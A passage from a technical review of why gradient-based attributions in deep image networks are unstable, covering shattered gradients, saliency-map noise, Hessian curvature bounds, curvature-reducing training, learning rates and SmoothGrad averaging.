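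For small β, this product is close to the square root of the variance, so the correlation is approximately 1/√(β²(L − 1) + 1). Balduzzi and colleagues shorten this to 1/(β√L), which describes how the correlation falls in very deep networks but gives 1 instead of 0.71 for 100 layers with β = 0.1.

| Network | Gradient variance | Correlation | Correlation for 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2⁻ᴸ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
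| Residual, no batch normalization | 2ᴸ | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The same, with each layer's output divided by √2 | 1 | (3/4)ᴸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | L | about 1/√L | 0.11 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | 1 + 0.01(L − 1) | about 1/√(1 + 0.01(L − 1)) | 0.71 |
| Highway, layer weighted by √(1/L) | 1 | (1 − 1/(2L))ᴸ | 0.61 |

The second and third rows differ only by a constant factor per layer. Dividing by √2 at each layer keeps the gradient at a constant size instead of letting it explode, but doesn't change the correlation. The last row is a simplified highway network, whose layers mix the old state and the new correction with fixed weights. As the network gets deeper, its correlation tends to 1/√e, about 0.61, but each layer contributes less.

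Balduzzi and colleagues also tested untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. All the networks had batch normalization, and each test used 256 random images from CIFAR-10 at a time. With two layers, the gradients for different images had a visible pattern of correlations, with or without residual connections. The pattern quickly disappeared as the plain networks got deeper, but it was still apparent in a 50-layer residual network with β = 0.1. The coin-flip assumption therefore seems to capture the main effect of depth on real images, although the proofs cover only fully connected layers.

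### The residual scale as a step size

The factor β multiplies a layer's correction just as the step size h does in forward Euler. The variance formula therefore shows what happens to gradients when the steps get shorter as the network gets deeper.

| β | Variance, 100 layers | Correlation, 100 layers | Correlation, 10,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/L | 1.01 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |
| 1/√L | 1.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
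| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With β = 1/L, the scaling used in flow-limit theorems, the variance and the correlation both tend to 1, so shattering disappears. At 100 layers, the angle between the gradients at two typical inputs is about 6°. With β = 1/√L, the variance tends to 2 and the correlation to 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is better than white noise, but the gradients are still 45° apart. With any fixed β, the correlation falls to zero as the number of layers L grows.

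When β = 1/L, the gradient of an untrained network is the same everywhere, but this may not hold after training. Independent random corrections mostly cancel, so L corrections of size 1/L add up to a total change of only about 1/√L. The untrained network therefore approaches the identity map as L grows, and its gradient is uniform because the layers do almost nothing. If training makes neighbouring layers act in the same direction, their corrections add up instead of cancelling. The network can then follow a flow that moves states a long way, and its gradient may change quickly between inputs.

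Within one row of the table, the correlation is roughly one divided by the gradient's typical length. Someone comparing normalized residual networks with different values of β could therefore predict shattering from gradient growth. The prediction fails for networks that control gradient size in another way, such as the rescaled residual network, which has a variance of 1 and a correlation of (3/4)ᴸ.

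To keep the gradients at typical inputs correlated, β also has to shrink as the depth L grows, at least as fast as 1/√L. The Euler condition doesn't depend on depth in this way, since a step short enough for stability on the test equation stays short enough however many steps the solver takes.

### What training does to shattering

These results are for networks with random weights, but the networks people want to explain are trained. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce shattering, and left open how shattering affects training.

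One experiment suggests that networks with badly shattered gradients are hard to train, and so are unlikely to be the ones people explain. It used plain networks that start out linear. Each layer receives both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with weights W and −W, so its output is W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx. Their gradient is therefore initially the same at every input. On CIFAR-10, these networks trained about as well as residual networks at depths of up to 198 layers. Ordinary plain networks got steadily worse with depth, and the deepest fell below the 40% accuracy of a linear classifier.

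The evidence from trained networks is less direct, and it is mixed. In the weightlifting video described earlier, Samek and colleagues observed an unstable gradient in VGG-16, a trained 16-layer network without residual connections. They compared nearby inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover, but only for one video and one output.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how densely the boundaries between a network's linear regions are packed around the data. The gradient is constant within a region and jumps at its boundaries. In some experiments, this density fell late in training while the network became more resistant to adversarial attacks, as we would expect if training reduced shattering. But when the weights started small, the density was a less reliable guide to how much the function varied. Counting boundaries also leaves out the size of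 each jump, so a network with few boundaries can still have an unstable gradient.

The opposite trend appears in gradients with respect to the weights. *Stiffness* (2019) measures how far apart two images must be before the weight gradients of their losses stop agreeing on average. According to *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025), this distance shrinks during training. Higher learning rates also gave shorter distances, even at the same training loss. But the weight gradient of a loss depends on the error on each example and the activations below each weight, as well as the backward signal. The distance could therefore shrink even if the network's input gradients became more stable.

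Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, compared versions of ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on ImageNet with different methods. Ordinary training gave noisy gradient maps, while adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, gave sparse maps with most pixel scores near zero. Because the architecture was the same, a theory of random weights based only on architecture can't explain the difference.

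Lunk and colleagues study two-layer networks trained with a close relative of adversarial training. They prove that, in the limit of many examples and units and very small image changes, this training selects an accurate classifier with a low average value of |∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + …, balanced against the network's complexity. A penalty on this sum favours gradients with many zeros. The result concerns only the size and sparsity of gradients, so it does not rule out a sparse gradient that highlights different pixels for two nearly identical images.

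### What makes saliency maps noisy

A saliency map displays the gradient of an image classifier as a picture, with one score per pixel. *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out that maps made from raw gradients typically look noisy. Many researchers attribute this noise to shattering. Samek and colleagues write that an explanation based on a shattered gradient inherits its noise. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that shattering causes the scattered pixels in their maps of a 121-layer network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the sharp local fluctuations of gradients in ReLU networks as the reason for smoothing its maps. Sarpong and Commey describe shattering as a known property of deep networks that grows with depth.

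A gradient map can be noisy without shattering, because noise is variation from pixel to pixel within a map, while shattering is a change in the gradient from one input to another. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a filter with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) moves across a 16 × 16 image in steps of two pixels, and the output is the sum of the results. The gradient is −1 at one pixel in every 2 × 2 block and 1 at the others, so the map shows a regular grid of dots. Because the function is linear, the map is the same for every image and correctly predicts the effect of any change to the image.

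Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace much of the pixel-to-pixel variation to operations that reduce an image's resolution, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. In ResNet50, the fine-grained variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, and the pattern was similar before and after training. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced this variation. Max-pooling can also make gradients unstable, because the whole gradient goes to the largest value in the window. If two values are 0.50 and 0.51, a change of 0.02 in one can move the gradient from one value to the other. Averaging avoids this because it always splits the gradient equally.

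Muzellec and colleagues also removed the fine-grained part of the gradient and used the rest to predict how small changes to the image affect the output. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient and much better than with a shuffled one. Much of the visible noise therefore seems to carry little information about the network's response, at least for the changes they tried.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the average spatial frequency of gradient maps in trained networks, which is high when scores vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Depth made little difference and residual connections only a slight one, while batch normalization generally increased the high frequencies a lot. They suggest that the result for residual connections needs reconciling with Balduzzi and colleagues'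 findings. The two may be compatible, since Mehrpanah and colleagues compared pixels within a map and Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs. Most of Mehrpanah and colleagues' networks also had only three to five layers, and at those depths the theoretical correlation between gradients at different inputs is still 0.03 to 0.13 even in a plain network.

The sharp corner in the ReLU seems to contribute to noisy maps. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve in a small convolutional network, the average frequency fell by almost half. In a vision transformer, though, the version with ReLUs had a slightly lower average frequency than one with the smoother GELU.

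### Irrelevant features as a rival explanation

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) argue that the noise in saliency maps comes from irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. A ReLU lets a feature through if its value is positive, whether or not the feature matters for the decision. Backpropagation then assigns a gradient to the pixels that feed into that feature.

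They tested this in several ways:

- They replaced the upper-left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on the altered images. Accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps still gave scores to the patch.
- In 100 correctly classified images, they switched off internal features belonging to the object or to the background. Switching off object features reduced the network's preference for the correct class much more.
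- They inspected the network's internal features and found that background features got through about as often as object features. This was a visual judgement, and they left a quantitative measurement to future work.
- In a larger network trained on ImageNet, they followed the gradient backward layer by layer. Background scores were small near the output and became more prominent towards the input.

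The patch experiment shows that some highlighted pixels carry no information about the correct class. Kim and colleagues call the maps untruthful for this reason, but the experiment doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful to the network. Changing a patch's pixels can affect the output even if the patch is useless for the task, and a nonzero gradient is then correct. For their numerical comparison of attribution methods, they put the same patch in every image, so training gives the network no reason to ignore changes to the patch. To test faithfulness, they would have had to alter the patch and compare the change in the output with the change predicted from the gradient.

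These experiments also do not rule out shattering, because none of them measures how the gradient changes between nearby images. Irrelevant features can put scores on the background of a map while shattering changes those scores from one image to the next. Kim and colleagues say that the patch result does not mean all of the noise comes from irrelevant features.

Comparing maps for slightly altered copies of one image would help separate the two causes. Noise from shattering should differ between copies and largely cancel in an average, whereas a fixed grid of dots or a steady response to the background should remain. In a relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images with several methods, replaced a share of them with a constant value and trained new networks on the modified images. In one test they replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured the remaining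 accuracy, and in the other they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels and measured the accuracy lost. In both tests, a lower score means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Highest-ranked pixels replaced | Lowest-ranked pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Input times gradient | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
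| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

Kim and colleagues' method, Rectified Gradient, blocks the gradient at every unit whose activation times gradient is below a threshold. It did best in both tests, while the plain gradient did no better than a random ranking. Averaging over noisy copies barely helped, which suggests that shattering was not the main problem in this network. The evidence is limited because the tests measure how useful the pixels are to a newly trained network, and the original network may have relied on different ones. Rectified Gradient and input times gradient also use the pixel values themselves, so part of their advantage may come from the image rather than from a better gradient.

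## Curvature as the quantity that governs attribution change

Shattered gradients keep their size but change from one input to the next, so limiting how much an attribution can change requires a bound on the derivative of the gradient. This derivative is the Hessian H(x), the matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Its norm ‖H(x)‖, the largest factor by which it stretches a vector, measures the curvature of f at x. A linear function has zero curvature even if its gradient is large.

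The difference between the gradients at two inputs x and y is the sum of all the small changes along the line between them:

∇f(y) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + t(y − x)) (y − x) dt

If the Hessian's norm is at most B everywhere on that line, then

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ B · ‖y − x‖

Yeh and colleagues conclude that the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient within a radius r is at most Br. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) derives the same bound for a curved path, with the path's length in place of the distance. It addresses an attacker who alters an image step by step to change its explanation while the output stays almost the same.

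The bound holds for both the steep line and the rippled line from the first section. For f(x) = 1000x, it is zero because the gradient is constant. For f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the second derivative reaches 10,000 in magnitude, so the gradient can change by at most 31.4 between x = 0 and x = 0.00314, and it actually changes by 20.

### Curvature relative to the gradient

Like max-sensitivity, the Hessian's norm depends on the scale of the network's output. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the Hessian's norm by the length of the gradient:

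C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Rescaling the output leaves this normalized curvature almost unchanged.

Normalized curvature limits how far an attribution can turn. If we ignore ε, the gradient turns by at most C radians per unit of distance. With C = 0.5 along a line of length 0.2, it turns by at most 0.1 radians, or about 6°, and its length changes by at most about 11%. The angle is usually more useful than the change in length because saliency maps display relative scores.

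Normalized curvature can be very high where the gradient is small. The function f = x₁² + x₂² has a Hessian of norm 2 everywhere, but its gradient has length 2d at distance d from the origin, so C = 1/d. This matches the earlier finding that the gradient's direction is least stable near the origin.

### How curvature builds up along a flow

Stability theory bounds the Jacobian of a flow, and a similar argument bounds the Jacobian's derivative. Each step of the following derivation is standard, but the derivation does not come from a published paper.

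Let x(t) solve dx/dt = g(x, t) from the input x₀. Let J(t) be the first derivative of x(t) with respect to x₀, and K(t) the second derivative, which takes two input perturbations and returns a change in the state. Differentiating the equation once and then again gives

J′ = AJ

K′ = AK + g″(J, J)

where A is the Jacobian of g and g″ is its second derivative. The term AK carries existing curvature forward, just as AJ carries a perturbation forward. The term g″(J, J) adds new curvature, and J appears twice because the flow has already stretched both perturbations. At time zero, J is the identity and K is zero.

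Suppose that perturbations grow at a rate of at most μ (the logarithmic norm of A is at most μ) and that g″ has a norm of at most M₂. The curvature added at time s is then at most M₂e^(2μs), and by the final time T it has grown by a factor of at most e^(μ(T−s)). Adding up the contributions gives

‖K(T)‖ ≤ ∫₀ᵀ e^(μ(T−s)) · M₂e^(2μs) ds = M₂ · e^(μT) · (e^(μT) − 1)/μ

For μ = 0, the bound is M₂T. The table uses M₂ = 1.

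| Growth rate μ | Time T | Bound on the Jacobian | Bound on its derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 23.6 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 54.6 | 1,463 |

In an expanding flow, the bound on curvature grows roughly as the square of the bound on the gradient. The curvature bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because the flow dx/dt = μx + ½M₂x² reaches it exactly at x₀ = 0.

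If the output is a linear readout of the final state with a gradient of length 1, the bound on K also bounds the Hessian of f. With T = 1, moving the input by 0.01 then changes the attribution by at most 0.24 when μ = 2 and by at most 0.0006 when μ = −2. A curved readout adds a term of up to S₂e^(2μT) to the Hessian of f, where S₂ is the largest norm of the readout's Hessian.

The same calculation works for residual layers. If each layer stretches perturbations by a factor of at most c, then after n steps of size h

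‖Kₙ‖ ≤ h · M₂ · cⁿ⁻¹ · (cⁿ − 1)/(c − 1)

For the first section's 20 contracting layers, with h = 0.25, c ≈ 0.87 and M₂ = 1, the curvature is at most 0.11. The step-size condition alone limits the change in the gradient to twice its maximum length, which is also about 0.11. For inputs less than 1 apart, the curvature gives a tighter limit on this change, and the limit shrinks as the inputs get closer.

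Step-size stability therefore limits attribution change if the layers also have bounded second derivatives. But contraction doesn't make the relative change vanish. In one dimension, the equations for J and K give (K/J)′ = g″J, so the normalized curvature is at most M₂(e^(μT) − 1)/μ. As a contracting flow gets longer, this bound levels off at M₂/|μ|, while the gradient shrinks towards zero. In several dimensions, the relative change can be larger because the gradient for a particular output may be much shorter than the bound on J.

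Srinivas and colleagues prove a discrete counterpart. For a chain of one-dimensional layers f₁, f₂, and so on, the chain rule gives

|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| · |f₁′| · |f₂′| ⋯ |fᵢ₋₁′|

Each layer contributes its own normalized curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. The printed formula also multiplies by the layer's own slope. This must be a slip, because it would mean that a single layer with a slope of 0.5 has at most half its own curvature. The result extends to layers with many units, where the bound includes an extra factor for the width of each layer.

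### Why ReLU layers escape the bound

A ReLU has no finite M₂, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The layer x − ReLU(x) never increases the distance between two inputs, so it passes any test of step-size stability. Yet its gradient is 1 just below zero and 0 just above it. The bound therefore doesn't apply to ReLU networks, so their shattered gradients don't contradict it.

Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU defined as (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), shows how the bound fails. Its second derivative is at most β/4. As β grows, the function approaches the ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, even though the slope still changes by only 1 in total. Most of that change happens over a width of about 0.4 when β = 10 and about 0.004 when β = 1,000.

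Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Hessian of a fully connected network by a sum over its layers. The term for layer m is the product of the activation's largest second derivative, the squared weight norms of layers 1 to m, and the unsquared weight norms of the layers above. The squares appear for the same reason as the two J's in the flow equation. The bound is finite for Softplus but very loose. For six layers with weight norms of 10 and β = 10, it is about 3 × 10¹², whereas they measured a Hessian norm of about 504 in a six-layer convolutional network with the same β.

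For ReLU networks, they replace the integral of the Hessian with a sum over the points where the path from x to y switches a unit on or off. If the output stays constant along the path, they bound the squared change in the gradient by N · P², where N is the number of these switches and P is the product of the layers' weight norms. But the gradient of a ReLU network has norm at most P, so its squared change is at most 4P². Their bound is therefore no help once the path crosses four switching points. Both bounds show that smaller weights limit the change.

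The Hessian of a ReLU network is also misleading in practice because it is zero away from the switching points, so software that computes it would report that every attribution is perfectly stable. Suppose 100 ReLUs switch on at evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and each adds 0.01 to the slope. The computed curvature is zero at almost every input, but the function closely follows x²/2, and moving by 0.1 changes the slope by about 0.1. Measuring the curvature of such a network requires comparing gradients at inputs a finite distance apart, as max-sensitivity does.

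### The attribution condition number

Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, tries to predict attribution stability from the singular values of the Jacobian. The attribution condition number is

κ(x) = σ₁(x) / median of the σₖ(x)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of all class scores with respect to the input. Katende argues that when κ is large, small perturbations produce unstable attributions even if the predictions are stable.

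This doesn't follow, because κ describes the Jacobian at one input, not how it changes between inputs. A linear network with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a κ of 10, but its attributions are the same everywhere. The rippled line has only one singular value, so its κ is always 1, even though its slope varies. A dominant singular value can even make an attribution more stable, as the analysis of Lyapunov exponents showed.

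Katende also proposes a single index of stability, the largest of four quantities over the data: the norm of the input Jacobian, the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights, and the square roots of two eigenvalues related to training. According to part (ii) of Theorem 4.2, a constant multiple of this index limits both the change in the output and the change in any attribution that depends smoothly on the Jacobian:

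‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ ≤ C₁ · (index) · ‖x − x′‖

Here A(x) is the attribution. The first half of the claim is correct, because the change in the output is the integral of the Jacobian. For attributions, the proof is only that "the same argument" applies. But the change in an attribution is the integral of the Jacobian's derivative, which the index doesn't include. The only Hessian in the index is taken with respect to the weights, not the input.

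The function f(x) = |x| is a counterexample. A network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and its Jacobian never exceeds 1 in size. The gradient is −1 at x = −0.001 and 1 at x = 0.001, a change of 2 over a distance of 0.002. This ratio grows without bound as the two points approach 0 from opposite sides, so no constant C₁ works. A constant that depends only on the index also fails for smooth functions, because sin(kx)/k has a slope of at most 1 for every k, but its second derivative reaches k.

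The experiments are consistent with this objection. Katende added small random perturbations to MNIST and CIFAR images and measured the average change in the gradient of the predicted class. Spectral quantities correlated only weakly with this change across images in both datasets, and on MNIST the correlations also varied between training runs. Katende concludes that the spectrum limits the range of instability but does not rank individual inputs. Without such a ranking, the spectrum is of little use for deciding whether to trust a particular attribution.

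Katende also compared networks trained with and without spectral regularization, which discourages extreme singular values. The last column gives a distance between the attribution distributions before and after perturbing the inputs, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Spectral regularization | Attribution condition number | Distance between attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1.183 | 220.4 |
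| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.124 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 1.270 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 1.260 | 14.1 |

The distance fell by a factor of 4.3 on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100, while the condition number hardly changed. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, the network labelled unstable had the lower condition number.

Part of the improvement may come from shorter gradients. Katende describes the measure as similar to a Fréchet distance, which in its usual form quadruples when all the scores double. Gradients about half as long would then produce most of the reduction without changing direction. The condition number doesn't depend on scale, so it would not change if the gradients only got shorter. The comparison also omits the networks' accuracy, so the regularized ones may have learned less.

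### Training networks to have less curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the Hessian more directly by adding its squared size to the training loss. They used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the norm used above. Computing every entry would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated the sum instead:

1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one.
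2. Compute the gradient and take its dot product with v.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the input, which gives Hv.
4. Square the length of Hv. Its average over many draws is the squared Frobenius norm.

They trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different penalties. They then added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. These networks used Softplus with β = 10 and no other regularization:

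| Weight of the penalty | Hessian norm | Correlation between maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 504 | 0.34 | 85.6% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 57 | 0.60 | 85.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 21 | 0.73 | 85.7% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 | 0.84 | 85.6% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 0.90 | 84.1% |
| 10⁻² | 0.4 | 0.94 | 80.1% |

Reducing the Hessian norm about 60-fold raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 without lowering accuracy. This is good evidence that curvature controls attribution stability, since the penalty targets curvature and the average weight norm fell by only about a third. But the maps add up absolute scores over the three colour channels, so a pixel whose score only changed sign would not affect the correlation.

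Lowering β also worked. With β = 1 and no penalty, the Hessian norm was 59 and the correlation was 0.61, almost the same as for the network in the second row. β alone doesn't determine a network's curvature, because rescaling the weights of the first and last layers can exactly offset a change in β, but this didn't happen in the networks trained from scratch.

With β = 10, strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the Hessian norm to 9.5 but raised the correlation only to 0.64. A network with the Hessian penalty and a similar norm of 8.5 reached 0.84. Weight decay probably helped less because it shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. Correlation ignores scale, so it should depend on normalized curvature (the Hessian norm divided by the gradient length), which stays the same if both shrink by the same factor. Dombrowski and colleagues did not report gradient lengths,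 which would test this explanation.

Other attribution methods benefited too. Replacing an ordinary ReLU network with one that used weight decay, Softplus and a Hessian penalty raised the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. The LRP rule in this test uses only positive weights in most layers, so it isn't equivalent to input times gradient, and the Hessian bound doesn't directly apply to it.

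Srinivas and colleagues avoid computing Hessians during training by penalizing the terms in their layer-by-layer bound. Each layer learns its own Softplus parameter β, which the training loss penalizes. They also fix the norms of the weight matrices at 1 and limit how much batch normalization can stretch its input. Ordinary Softplus equals ln(2)/β at zero, which becomes very large when β is small, so they subtract this value. The resulting function approaches the line x/2 as β goes to zero. They report lower curvature and more stable gradients than in standard networks, with similar accuracy.

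Adversarial training may reduce curvature indirectly. Yeh and colleagues prove that for a smooth two-class network, the loss under attacks of size ε is at most the sum of the ordinary loss, ε times the average gradient length, and ε²/2 times the average of the largest nearby Hessian norm. Minimizing the loss under attack doesn't necessarily minimize the terms in its upper bound, so this is only a possible explanation of why the method might work. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Shorter gradients could account for some of the fall in max-sensitivity.

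All of these methods produce a different network. They can help someone choosing how to train a model, but not someone who has to explain a decision an existing model has made.

### Learning rates and vision transformers

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a high learning rate lowers curvature without extra computation. They apply the Euler step-size condition to training instead of to layers. Gradient descent is the forward Euler method applied to gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously down the loss gradient, with the learning rate η as the step size. Near a minimum, training is stable only if every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights is at most 2/η. Raising η from 0.005 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 400 to 4, so training can't settle in a minimum sharper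 than that.

An existing theorem bounds the network's squared gradient with respect to the input by its squared gradient with respect to the weights, divided by a factor that depends on the layers. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine this bound with the previous result to conclude that a higher learning rate should also lower the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, on average.

The proof has two weak points. It shows that an upper limit on the input curvature falls as the learning rate rises, but the curvature itself could rise if it started far below the limit. It also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, but most of the networks in the experiments used ReLUs, which are not differentiable at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of a class probability rather than the class score, which makes the Hessian nonzero in a ReLU network, but this curvature comes from converting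 scores into probabilities. With two classes, it changes only the length of the gradient within a linear region, and any change in direction comes from units switching on or off.

The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. They used a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, each trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and stopped at a similar training loss. For each of 500 images per network, a search was run for the small change to the image that turned the gradient the most. The sensitivity score is the distance between the gradients before and after the change, with both scaled to length 1, minus a small penalty for changing the prediction. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36°, and 0.10 to about 6°.

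| Training method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

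The high learning rate was 100 times the ordinary one for ResNet50 and for the transformer's main layers. It was only 10 times the ordinary one for the transformer's final classifier, because a single high rate made training unstable. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the method in the third row explicit curvature regularization, but it penalizes the length of the gradient. It worked about as well as the high learning rate and took roughly four times as long to train. The last row shows that sensitivity is not enough on its own to judge a network. Replacing the ReLUs in a trained ResNet50 made its attributions almost perfectly stable, but the network was then no better than guessing among ten classes.

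The effect in the vision transformer, a drop from about 6° to 4°, is much smaller than in ResNet50. The baseline is also unusual because it used ReLUs, while vision transformers normally use the smooth GELU activation. The version with GELU from the start had a sensitivity of 0.07, the same as the ReLU version trained with a high learning rate. The table therefore doesn't show that a high learning rate would steady the attributions of a standard vision transformer.

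Results on smaller images were mixed. In a smaller transformer, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.29 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.69 to 0.65 on STL10, a dataset with few labelled images. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the weak result on STL10 to overfitting. The sensitivity of integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 was already low, at 0.10, and did not improve. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty on gradient length instead raised the sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.35 to 0.57.

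These experiments measure how far the gradient turns, which Mehrpanah and colleagues treat as a proxy for curvature. The results show that the learning rate can strongly affect attribution stability, at least in convolutional networks, but they do not show that it does so through the Hessian. A direct test would measure normalized curvature in smooth networks trained at different learning rates and check whether it accounts for the difference in attribution stability.

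Curvature is also the wrong quantity for attributions that don't use gradients. Some explanations of transformers are maps of the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on the others. On Imagenette, the high learning rate raised the sensitivity of the average attention map from 0.03 to 0.11, and that of a map combining the layers from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain this through entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly. Higher learning rates concentrated the attention, and because the weights for each position add up to 1, two concentrated distributions can differ more than two nearly even ones.

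## Noise injection and averaging as ways to steady attributions

Someone who has to explain an existing network can't retrain it to lower its curvature, but they can average its gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. The best-known method of this kind, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input N times and computes

SG(x) = (1/N) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each entry of the noise vector εₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad* suggests setting σ to 10–20% of the range of the pixel values and using about 50 samples.

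### The gradient of a smoothed function

Let F(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where E is the average over the noise. F is a blurred version of the network, and its gradient is

∇F(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Swapping the derivative and the average is valid for any network with bounded gradients. This includes ReLU networks, because the noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner. SmoothGrad therefore converges to the exact gradient of F as N grows.

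Stein's lemma gives the same gradient without any derivative of f:

∇F(x) = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad matches a version of LIME, a method that explains a network by fitting a simple model to its outputs around the input. With enough samples, the SmoothGrad scores are the slopes of the best linear fit to the network's outputs at the noisy inputs.

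Applying the lemma to each entry of the gradient gives the Hessian of F. If the gradient of f is never longer than G, it follows that

‖∇F(y) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · (G/σ) · ‖y − x‖

Averaging turns a bound on the size of the gradient, which step-size conditions can provide, into a bound on how fast the attribution changes, even for ReLU networks. If the gradient's size is at most G and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance d changes the averaged gradient by at most √(2/π)·Gd/σ, or about 0.8Gd/σ. With G = 1 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.01 changes the averaged gradient by at most 0.016. Agarwal and colleagues state this bound with ½ in place of √(2/π), but ½ is too small because for f(x) = |x|, where G = 1, the averaged gradient has a slope of about 0.8/σ at zero.

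For the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), averaging multiplies the ripple by e^(−(1000σ)²/2):

| σ | Range of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.07 to 7.07 |
| 0.002 | −0.35 to 2.35 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 |

Suppose the gradient of a real network is the sum of a steady part and an erratic part that is independent between noisy copies. Averaging over N copies keeps the steady part and divides the typical length of the erratic part by √N, which is about 7 for 50 copies. Averaging does not reduce noise that is the same in every copy.

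### What the average explains

Because the averaged gradient describes F, it can mispredict how the network itself responds to small changes. For the rippled line at x = 0 with σ = 0.003, moving x to 0.0015 raises the output by 0.0115. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 0.0165, while the averaged gradient predicts only 0.0017. Moving x to 1 raises the output by 1.01, but the plain gradient predicts 11 and the averaged gradient predicts 1.11. The choice of σ therefore determines how large a change the attribution explains.

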